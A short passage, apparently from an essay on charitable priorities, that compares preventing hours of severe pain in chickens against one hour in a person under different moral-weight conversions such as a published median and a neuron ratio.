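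Some choices do not require a precise number. Suppose the same money could prevent either 10,000 hours of severe pain in chickens or one such hour in a person. Even if we divide the published median by 500, Laing's largest correction, the chickens' pain is equivalent to more than six hours of human pain. Someone who thinks that hours of pain add up across individuals should help the chickens on every conversion used here. If the choice were between 100 chicken-hours and one human hour, the charity would help the chickens if it used the median but the person if it used the neuron ratio, so it would have to decide which to use.
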